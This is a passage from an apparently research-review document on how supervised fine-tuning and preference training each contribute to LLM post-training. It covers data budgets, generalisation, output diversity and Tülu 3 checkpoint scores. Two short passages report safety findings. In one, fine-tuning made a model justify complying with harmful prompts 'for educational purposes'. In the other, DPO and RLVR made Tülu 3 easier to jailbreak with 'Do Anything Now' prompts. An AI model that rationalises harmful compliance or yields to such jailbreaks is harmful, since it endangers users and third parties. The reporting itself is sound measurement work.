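Raghavendra and colleagues then examined which errors the extra examples reduced. The training solutions all had the same layout, with a chain of sub-questions and answers followed by a marker and the final number. GPT-4o labelled each wrong answer as having a layout error, an arithmetic error, a reasoning error or some combination of these. Layout errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. The paper also reports that total mistakes track reasoning errors ($r^2=0.98$) more closely than layout errors ($r^2=0.93$). Each figure is based on only four versions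 of the model, so that difference means little, and the shapes of the error curves are better evidence of what the extra examples fixed.

They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's thousand examples and compared it with a copy trained on a thousand GSM8K solutions. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, judging the two models' answers with LIMA's grading instructions, preferred the LIMA version in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K version in 0.24%. A preference test of the kind that supported the superficial alignment hypothesis can therefore favour a model that is much worse at solving mathematics problems.

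This shows that a few examples are not always enough. It is weaker evidence that the models gained a new skill, because Raghavendra and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models learned to apply reasoning they already had, and they report accuracy rather than pass@k. In a later summary of the work, Raghavendra describes further SFT as useful but expensive for what it adds, which is why a follow-up paper covers how to split one budget between SFT and preference data.

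### Teaching a skill or bringing it out

Nathan Lambert thinks post-training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, which he calls the elicitation view. In Interconnects in March 2025, he compared post-training to a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a fixed chassis and engine, then gains a lot of speed by improving the aerodynamics. His example is a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two releases while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

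Lambert thinks the intuition behind LIMA is sound but that the paper draws the wrong lesson from it. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but harder skills need more. He doubts that Meta would train its chat models on LIMA's dataset alone.

Lambert discusses a counterexample, the mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct-2, on which performance kept improving with up to 14.3 million training instructions. Needing millions of examples to bring out an ability seems odd if the base model already had it. Lambert replies that most of the improvement comes early in training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems reaches much higher scores than fine-tuning on the millions of examples did.

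The first reply is weak, since a learner starting from nothing would also gain most at the beginning. The second is stronger, because a few thousand verdicts of right or wrong contain very little information about how to do mathematics, so most of the ability must have come from somewhere else. This shows that the base model already had ability that training could bring out, but it leaves open whether the millions of examples also taught it something. Lambert himself accepts that post-training can teach new skills, and says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

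Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the dispute measurable. They ask how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $P$ a program that can use those weights. The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or weight changes it needs, in compressed form. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the shortest program found so far gives an upper bound on it.

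On GSM8K, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that. Pretraining was essential, since the best score for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 67.6% with its pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones.

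This partly reconciles the two camps. A model can reach a decent score with almost no added information, but the final gains take a lot. SmolLM3, the smallest model in the study, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. Some of the early gain is probably due to layout again.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separately tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment, and found that this part was enough for safety and for removing toxic language but left a gap in school mathematics. The method adjusted only the model's output layer, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to count only what adjusting that layer can achieve as superficial.

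The most direct challenge to elicitation starts from a model with nothing to elicit. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, gave models random weights, skipped pretraining, and went straight to SFT on worked solutions. They trained one set of models on 3.2 million mathematics examples and another on about 2.6 million programming examples, with roughly 100 billion tokens of training in each run. The results for the 14-billion-parameter size, in percent solved on one attempt, were:

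| Test | Base model, lenient scoring | SFT from random weights | SFT after full pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, school competition problems | 56.5 | 79.2 | 92.5 |
| AIME 2024, harder competition problems | 7.3 | 41.7 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v5, competitive programming | 8.8 | 51.0 | 60.3 |

Adding 10 billion tokens of general text before SFT, less than a thousandth of the usual amount, raised the AIME score from 41.7% to 57.7% and the programming score from 51.0% to 53.9%. The AIME gain is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems.

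SFT can evidently teach competition mathematics and programming, at least when the training set is enormous, but this doesn't show that it does so in a normal pipeline. LIMA's training set was more than 100,000 times smaller than the ones in these runs, and fine-tuning a model pretrained on 18 trillion tokens may mostly draw out what it has already learned. Hassid and colleagues also point out that these two subjects need little knowledge of the world, which makes them well suited to training without pretraining.

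Other recent findings are similarly split. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites work in which fine-tuning on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. Those examples can hardly have taught the model correct mathematics. The survey also cites studies in which SFT raised pass@k, so that the model could solve problems it had previously failed on every attempt.

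### Whether the gains carry over

A model that has learned a skill should be able to use it on problems unlike its training examples, which is harder than solving new problems from the same source. In *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026), fine-tuning on a collection of mathematics problems substantially improved results on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, while the average on four general tests barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.9%.

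The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) sums up the pessimistic view. In its arithmetic and navigation tasks, models trained by SFT learned the rules they had practised but failed when the rules changed. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better, though they still needed SFT first to make their output format stable. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics carried over to other subjects in some models but not others.

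Hassid and colleagues gave mathematics problems to models fine-tuned on code, and programming problems to models fine-tuned on mathematics. After SFT on code, the fully pretrained 14-billion-parameter model solved 0.1% of MATH-500. Before SFT, it had solved 13.6% under strict scoring and 56.5% under lenient scoring. After SFT on mathematics, the same base model solved 0.0% of LiveCodeBench v5.

Scores that close to zero look more like a formatting failure than lost knowledge. A model trained on 100 billion tokens of programming solutions may well answer every question with a program, and strict scoring counts only boxed answers. Hassid and colleagues report lenient scores only for the base models, so the size of this effect is unknown. Whatever the cause, the failure still affects people using the model.

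Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, have the strongest result in the other direction. They fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions that included the false starts and checks along the way. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and a program discarded those with wrong final answers. They then changed the training data and kept the rest of the recipe:

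| Test | Base model | Long model solutions | Short model solutions | Short human solutions | Long solutions to a number game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v2, programming | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 20.4 | 43.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 38.4 | 53.0 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 61.3 |

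Training on mathematics alone added almost 18 points in programming and 19 in science. The last column is the most interesting for the dispute about elicitation. Countdown is a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target, using only basic arithmetic. Training on it still raised the AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%. The game can't have taught the algebra or geometry in those problems, so the model must have known it already. It seems to have learned from the game to try an approach, check it, and go back if necessary.

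Ren and colleagues found that this depends on the length of training and the size of the model. After one pass through the data, they saw the same weak transfer as earlier studies. Several scores outside mathematics fell at first and passed the base model's level only with further training, so weak transfer in a study that stopped early may reflect too little training. With the same data and recipe, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained little or got worse, even in mathematics, and wrote long answers without much benefit.

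Although the examples were all mathematics, SFT on the long solutions also made the model more likely to comply with harmful prompts. Phrases that justified complying, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of its responses to these prompts, compared with 6.3% for the base model. Fine-tuning on a skill can evidently also affect manners, which the common claim attributes to human feedback.

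The amount of training probably explains much of the conflict between Ren's results and those of Hassid and colleagues. Ren's main run covered at most about 2.7 billion tokens of solutions, compared with 100 billion for Hassid. When Ren and colleagues doubled both the learning rate and the number of passes and kept the rate from falling, scores dropped broadly, including in mathematics. Moderate training on one subject seems to improve a capable model's performance in others, but extreme training may reduce it. Neither study tested the mix of many subjects that commercial developers normally use in SFT.

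### Who writes the examples

People wrote LIMA's answers, but developers no longer usually make SFT data for reasoning this way. Yu and colleagues report that developers normally copy answers from frontier models or use automated pipelines. Hassid and colleagues used datasets whose mathematics problems came from a web forum and whose programming problems came from existing collections. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ wrote the mathematics solutions. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the programs, which QwQ then checked.

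*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* points out that SFT has no direct means of finding a behaviour that its examples lack. SFT therefore depends on what the writer of the examples could already do. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, learned through reinforcement learning to backtrack and check its work. When a new model learns those habits from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, a stage-by-stage comparison attributes them to SFT. It can attribute the effects of human feedback to SFT in the same way.

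Ren's table includes a rare comparison of short human and model solutions to the same problems. Training on the model's solutions gave scores 20 points higher in programming and 19 points higher in following instructions than training on the human ones. The human solutions left the trained model worse than its base on every test shown. This comparison is a poor guide to what human experts could supply, because the human solutions were of mixed quality and often skipped steps. Yu and colleagues cite another possible reason for the gap, which is that text written by a language model may be easier for another model to learn from. Model-paraphrased solutions can outperform human-made ones even when they contain errors.

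Ren's 51-point rise on AIME is thus a very large gain from task-specific fine-tuning, and nobody wrote or rated solutions for the training set. Human judgement may have shaped Qwen3-32B earlier, but the new model's training data doesn't show how much.

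## One data budget split between demonstrations and preferences

Studies that scale up SFT on one skill measure what more examples add, but not whether the same effort would have helped more if it had gone into preference data. Testing that requires fixing the model, the skill and the total number of training items, and changing only the mix of demonstrations and preferences. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) did this in *Balancing the Budget*, with more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. Their study is probably the most direct test of the common claim so far.

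### Four skills and five ways to divide the data

Raghavendra and colleagues used base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, all under 10 billion parameters. The budget ranged from 100 to 20,000 training items, of which 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0% went to SFT. For example, with a budget of 10,000 and an SFT share of 25%, they trained a model on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 preferences. They mostly used DPO for the second stage. They repeated part of the work with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from answers individually labeled good or bad, and saw similar patterns.

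Each model learned one of four skills:

| Skill | Demonstrations | Preferences | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit posters' summaries of their own posts | People's choices between two summaries | Win rate against the poster's summary, judged by GPT-4o |
| Helpfulness | The answer that people rated highest | The highest-rated and lowest-rated answers | Win rate against a reference answer, judged by GPT-4o |
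| Following instructions | Model-written examples from the Tülu 3 project | Model-written pairs from the same project | IFEval, checked by a program |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o's solutions, kept if the final answer was right | A small Llama model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | GSM8K |

The study's data sources limit what it can show about human feedback. In mathematics, no person wrote or judged the training solutions. In helpfulness, both the demonstrations and the preference pairs were selected using human ratings. The study compares human writing with human judgement only in summarization, where the writing was weak, since OpenAI had found in 2020 that readers often prefer a model's summary to the poster's own. For the other three skills, the study compares two ways of training on similar information.

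### More preferences as the budget grows

SFT alone worked best for budgets under 1,000 items. With larger budgets, mixes with more preferences did better, and Raghavendra and colleagues suggest about three preferences for every demonstration. In summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 items with a 25% SFT share worked about as well as 20,000 items with a 75% share.

That last result is surprising because the larger set has more of both kinds of data. It contains 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preferences, compared with 1,250 and 3,750 in the smaller set, yet the model trained on it was no better. In mathematics, repetition may be part of the reason, since GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems and 15,000 solutions must include more than one to the same problem. Long SFT may also make a model harder to improve afterwards, as other researchers have found with reinforcement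 learning.

At least for these skills and models of this size, a developer who already has about a thousand demonstrations gains more from another preference than from another demonstration, contrary to the common claim. The next hundred dollars is therefore probably better spent on preferences. The claim is more accurate about the total gain in mathematics, where SFT produced most of the score. Even the best split improved only modestly on SFT alone, and preference training alone achieved little.

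Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, repeated the experiment on more models, up to 14 billion parameters. They also replaced DPO in some runs with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each one scores against the rest. Instead of looking for the single best split, they looked for all the splits that come close to it:

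$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\{\,r\in[0,1]:\;P(r)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'}P(r')\,\}$$

Here $r$ is the share of the budget that goes to SFT, $P(r)$ is the score of the resulting model, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss the developer will tolerate. If the best split scores 60% and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, every split that scores at least 54% is in the set. For most tasks, the set covered 55 to 75% of the possible range at that tolerance.

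This is compatible with the finding that a good split can replace a fourfold increase in data. Scores rise slowly with data, so a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in the amount needed. Under the SFT power law for Llama 3 8B in mathematics, a 10% lower score corresponds to less than half the data. A split that Wang and colleagues count as near-optimal could therefore waste half the data budget.

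They also found that scores for budgets below 5,000 items were noisy and sometimes fell as data increased, so they left those budgets out of their main analysis. This makes the earlier study's threshold of 1,000 items approximate. But they agree with the earlier study that using no SFT is a poor choice. That split consistently did worse than the others, so they dropped it when they varied the relative price of the two kinds of data.

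Both studies trained models on one skill at a time and tested them on prompts much like the training prompts. A commercial model learns many skills together, and demonstrations of one skill may help or harm another, so the best split for a whole pipeline could be quite different.

### Why preference training fails without demonstrations

When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on base models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any of the four skills. The larger ones eventually improved at summarization and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. Researchers call this a cold-start problem.

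One test question shows how it arises. A shopper must choose between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered $200 and showed no working, although the prompt asked for numbered steps.

The preference pairs for mathematics consisted mostly of worked solutions, which this model rarely writes. Suppose the base model gives both solutions in a pair a log-probability of −200 (an invented but reasonable figure for a text it finds very unlikely). DPO then raises the better one to −190 and lowers the worse one to −210. With $\beta=0.1$, the value inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss becomes

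$$0.1\times\big[(-190+200)-(-210+200)\big]=2$$

and the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.13. Little is left to gain, so the pair now has much less effect on training. But the better solution still has a log-probability of −190, and the model will go on giving one-line answers. It has learned to rank two texts that it would almost never write.

By contrast, SFT on the same solution minimizes the negative log-probability itself, which would still be 190, so training keeps raising the probability of the solution's tokens until they are likely. The model's own answers then resemble the ones in the preference pairs, so making one kind more probable than the other changes what users see.

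Raghavendra and colleagues emphasize DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. Step-by-step solutions differ greatly from what the base model writes, so the penalty holds training back. To test this, they weakened the penalty by lowering $\beta$, and the mathematics scores of models trained without SFT rose slightly. This fits both their explanation and the arithmetic, since with $\beta=0.01$ the same movement would reduce the loss only to 0.60 and training would keep changing the model. But the gain was too small for a weaker penalty to replace demonstrations.

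A few demonstrations recovered most of the lost performance. Raghavendra and colleagues compared SFT shares of 10%, 1% and zero, using 10,000 items and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They report that giving SFT less than 10% of the budget improved results on GSM8K by 15 to 20%. The benefit grew more gradually for instruction following.

They then read 50 test answers from each version of the model and noted whether each answer was right, showed any steps, and followed the exact layout. Preference training alone made the model show steps more often, but it did not teach the layout or make the answers meaningfully more accurate. The preference-only model's answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 for the training solutions and 289 for the base model's answers. On the boots question, it wrote eight numbered lines and repeated the same meaningless sum in five of them.

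In one example, a model trained on 1,000 demonstrations laid out its solution perfectly but subtracted five dollars instead of adding them, and answered $94. With 9,000 preferences added to its training, it kept the layout and reached the correct answer, $104. One example proves little, but this one is nearly the reverse of the usual account, in which demonstrations teach skills and preferences adjust the presentation. Here a small set of demonstrations mostly taught the presentation. In mathematics, presentation also affects accuracy, because a model that writes out its steps can use each result in the next.

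The scoring scheme for the preference data probably contributed to this pattern. GPT-4o scored each solution from 1 to 5. A solution with perfect layout but a wrong answer received 3. A correct solution with a layout flaw, such as ending with "Thus, the answer is 16" instead of the bare number, received 4, and only a correct solution with perfect layout received 5. The model therefore learns mathematics from pairs scored 5 and 3, and layout from pairs scored 5 and 4.

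The runs described as having no SFT still relied on it indirectly. The solutions in their preference pairs came from a Llama model trained on 1,000 demonstrations, because the base model was too weak to produce useful ones. The base model could not learn well from these solutions as preference pairs. DPO and KTO were also used offline here, so they trained on a fixed set of answers and never on the model's new attempts. A method that scored the base model's own attempts would avoid the mismatch between those attempts and the training answers, provided some of the attempts were good. The failure is well established for offline preference training of small models, but it doesn't show that every kind of reinforcement learning needs SFT first.

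### What a label costs

A budget counted in items doesn't account for any difference in price between a demonstration and a preference. For the mathematics data, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each solution from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each preference, at February 2025 prices. For human work, they use estimates from other papers of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference.

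They conclude that a human demonstration costs between one and two times as much as a human preference. Their figures give a range of about 0.75 to 1.5 times, so a demonstration could cost less than a preference. But the price for demonstrations comes from a 2021 paper on building benchmarks and is probably far too low for an expert's full solution to a difficult problem.

Suppose a developer has $5,000 for human labels and pays $0.75 per demonstration. The whole budget would buy about 6,670 demonstrations for SFT. Alternatively, a quarter of it would buy about 1,670 demonstrations, and the remaining $3,750 would buy about 5,600 preferences. Getting this mix of labels from GPT-4o instead would cost about $10. Fine-tuning adds very little to the human-label budget, since training the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 10,000 examples took about an hour and cost about $1.75 in graphics processor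 rental.

Raghavendra and colleagues recalculated their results with demonstrations costing from a fifth to ten times as much as preferences. At most of these prices, the best plan was still some SFT followed by a larger amount of preference data. Spending mainly on SFT was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences.

A later study from the same university, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), uses higher prices. It estimates that a human preference sample costs $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowd workers. Synthetic samples cost $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization, almost all of it for having a language model judge each pair 32 times. For $100, a developer could buy 76 human samples or about 9,800 synthetic ones for helpfulness. With equal budgets of up to $1,000, models trained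 on synthetic data were at least as good as those trained on human data. The choice between human and synthetic data may therefore affect a developer's bill more than the best split between demonstrations and preferences.

### Unfamiliar prompts

The budget studies tested models on familiar kinds of prompt. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared SFT and RLHF on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, an older study first released in 2023. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles as well. For general instructions, they tested existing models built on the same LLaMA on three sets of prompts: one like the training data, a broader collection called AlpacaEval, and one whose prompts each contained several dependent steps. GPT-4 compared the models' answers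 with reference answers.

RLHF beat SFT on every set. The evidence that it also *generalizes* better, meaning that its score drops less when the prompts become unfamiliar, is mixed, though people often cite the study for this stronger finding. The two methods' scores dropped by about the same amount on news articles and on AlpacaEval, and RLHF's dropped clearly less only on the prompts with several steps. In direct comparisons between the two models, RLHF's lead also grew a little on AlpacaEval.

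Kirk and colleagues also used human preferences without further training the language model. The SFT model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. This beat RLHF at summarizing both Reddit posts and news articles. Evidently, the SFT model could already write better summaries than the RLHF model usually did, and the human judgements were used to find them. RLHF did better on general instructions, so picking the best of 16 answers does not account for everything that preference training added.

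### Loss of variety at each stage

One drawback of RLHF in the same study was less varied summaries. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and the RLHF model's summaries resembled one another much more closely than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. A test for logical contradictions between summaries found no real difference. Keeping the RLHF model closer to the SFT model reduced variety further. They saw no meaningful difference in variety on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

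Variety matters for pass@k, since sixteen attempts are worth more than one only if they differ.

Kirk and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with each other, so they could not tell how much variety SFT itself had removed from the base model. Three studies measured this using checkpoints from different training stages. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) had each version of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, write ten answers to a prompt, then measured how unpredictable an answer remained to a separate base model given the other nine, with a discount for incoherent text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared the meanings of 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 7B across 15 tasks. Yang's dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), estimates how many next tokens a model is effectively choosing between as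 it writes a story.

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Model | SFT | Preference training | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (Khoriaty and colleagues) | −32 | −9 | −1 | 58 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| An open RLHF pipeline (Yang) | −42 | −4 | not measured | 54 |

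In every row, SFT removed more variety than preference training did, although the rows use different measures and can't be compared with each other. In the open RLHF pipeline, DPO and reinforcement learning against a reward model had nearly the same effect. SFT doesn't always have the larger effect, however. Yang found that SFT narrowed OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, but in the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO narrowed the model by 25.6% and SFT by 14.9%.

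Karouzos and colleagues think the training data explains much of the difference between the two Olmo 3 lines. Two other models wrote all the SFT answers for Think, which reasons at length before it replies, whereas the answers for Instruct came from more sources. The comparison is imperfect because the developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after Think's SFT, so Instruct had already lost much of its variety and regained some. A third line, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the base model's variety.

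These results weaken the common complaint that human feedback makes models repetitive. Much of the loss of variety happens earlier, when a model learns to imitate a limited set of answers. Even the losses in the Olmo 3 preference column are weak evidence about human raters, because the preference pairs came largely from language models.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on correct answers only, for tasks where a program could check them. On the programming test MBPP, 38% of the narrowing remained, and the rest came from wrong answers disappearing. On IFEval, 83% remained, so the models had fewer ways of getting the answer right. On GSM8K, variety fell sharply without any visible loss in what the model could solve. The base model solved 56% of problems on a single attempt and the finished Think model solved 93%, but with 16 attempts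 every version solved between 94% and 97%.

A story prompt has no single correct answer. The finished Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the base model's variety in creative writing, yet a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The finished models are the better choice for a reader who wants one story, but a reader who asks for sixteen will get stories that are much the same.

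## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: gains measured stage by stage

The budget studies trained small models on one skill at a time. To measure what each stage adds when a model learns many skills together, researchers need the developer to publish the checkpoints between stages. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes them for its Tülu and Olmo models, along with the training data. Outside researchers downloaded SFT, DPO and final checkpoints from both families without special access in autumn 2026 for *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026).

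### What went into Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and trained them in three stages:

| Stage | Amount of data | Source of the answers | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts | Mostly language models, some people | None |
| DPO | 271,409 pairs at 8B, 334,302 at 70B | A pool of language models, including Tülu 3 after SFT | GPT-4o |
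| RLVR | 29,946 problems | The model in training | A program |

Much of the SFT stage was task-specific fine-tuning. About 36% of its prompts were mathematics problems and 15% were programming tasks. GPT-4o wrote about 220,000 of the mathematics solutions. People contributed mainly prompts, such as 100,000 that users typed into a public chatbot. Volunteers and paid writers also supplied roughly 17,000 conversations and answers.

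For most of Tülu 3's preference data, four models answered each prompt and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer the rejected one. The DPO gains are therefore evidence about preference training, but very little evidence about human raters.

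RLVR used problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and prompts with constraints like those in IFEval, so this stage in effect trained the model for three of the tests below.

### Scores after each stage

| Skill | Test | 8B: SFT | DPO | RLVR | 70B: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
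| Code | HumanEval+, ten attempts | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Knowledge | PopQA, facts about obscure subjects | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Chat | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Safety | Average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
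| All | Average of twelve tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

DPO helped most with chat. It nearly doubled the 70B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. That test alone accounts for more than half of DPO's gain in the model's average score.

But DPO also raised MATH scores by 10.5 points for the 8B model and 8.6 for the 70B model, which is hard to attribute to tone. The scoring program looked for the final answer in three formats, so tidier layout alone should not have raised scores much.

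On the knowledge benchmarks, MMLU scores rose by 3 to 4 points while PopQA scores stayed flat or fell. A model can reason before choosing an option on MMLU, whereas PopQA only requires it to recall a fact. DPO probably made the models better at using knowledge they already had and added few new facts, if any.

The flat code scores are less informative because a HumanEval+ problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. A model that became more reliable on its first attempt would therefore score only slightly higher.

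Tülu 3 learned what to refuse mostly from SFT, although preference training usually teaches this. When Lambert and colleagues left the safety examples out of the 8B model's SFT data, its safety score dropped from 93.1 to 74.7. DPO and RLVR made the finished model easier to trick. On "Do Anything Now" prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its rules, the 8B model's score fell from 88.3 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR. Its score on XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, rose slightly.

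RLVR added 3.3 points on GSM8K at 8B and nothing at 70B, where the score was already 93.5. But at 405B, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and 75 steps of RLVR then raised it to 67.3. Ai2 could do little hyperparameter tuning at that size, so poor settings may explain the drop.

Chance also affects these scores. Lambert and colleagues repeated the 70B SFT run with three random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples, and got averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. They kept the best checkpoint, and DPO improved on it by 3.6 points, which is not much larger than the 2.6-point difference between the best and worst seeds. At 8B, five seeds gave averages within 0.3 points of each other, so the 4.1-point gain there is much less likely to be due to chance.

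### Mathematics on a held-out test

Ai2 set aside a second group of tests and did not look at Tülu 3's scores on them while developing the recipe. One of these, DeepMind Mathematics, covers 56 kinds of problem. It gives a very different result from MATH. The table shows how many points three parts of the 8B model's training were worth:

| Test | Mathematics examples in SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
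| GSM8K | 12.1 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| MATH | 8.0 | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (held out) | 9.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

The SFT column shows what the model lost when Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT without the mathematics examples. The other columns show what each later stage added to the model from the previous stage.

Preference training (DPO) raised scores on the familiar tests about as much as the mathematics examples did. On the held-out test, the examples added 9 points, while DPO added less than one. The 70B model scored 49.7 after SFT, 49.4 after DPO and 49.8 after RLVR, so neither later stage helped noticeably. This is probably the best evidence in the Tülu 3 results for the common claim.

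Lambert and colleagues suspect a formatting problem. MATH often expects answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the trained models kept using LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it wasn't requested. This often disrupted their written reasoning and prevented the scoring program from finding the answer. The problem could be hiding a real improvement from DPO, but we can't tell from the existing scores how large it would be.

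DPO raised the average score on five held-out tests from 29.9 to 31.9 for the 8B model and from 41.0 to 44.4 for the 70B model. Its effect on individual tests varied with model size. The score for following unfamiliar constraints rose from 17.6 to 23.9 at 8B but fell slightly at 70B, from 26.8 to 26.4. On a hard set of 148 programming tasks, the score nearly doubled at 70B, from 12.2 to 23.0, but fell by 2 points at 8B.

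### What SFT added before Tülu 3

Tülu 3's published tables start with the SFT checkpoint, so they don't show how much SFT improved the base model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, shows this for the previous generation. The researchers trained copies of Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, on 14 preference datasets. They also compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

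The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which a language model rates each answer on several qualities separately. The last two columns below are alternatives, each starting from the SFT model:

| Skill | Llama 2 base | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 52.0 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 |
| Reasoning, including mathematics | 37.0 | 47.8 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| Coding | 30.7 | 45.1 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
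| Truthfulness | 32.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| Safety | 32.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Instruction following | not reported | 44.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 |

These scores fit the common claim fairly well. SFT added 10.8 points in reasoning and 14.4 in coding, while the better preference method added 4.2 in reasoning and 2.6 in coding. Some of SFT's gain must come from teaching the base model to answer in a format the tests accept, as in the earlier studies of mathematics examples.

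Better preference data mattered most for instruction following and truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues summarize the gain as up to 8%, although truthfulness rose by 12.7 points with UltraFeedback. Factual knowledge hardly changed across the 14 datasets, with the DPO models all scoring between 54.7 and 55.7.

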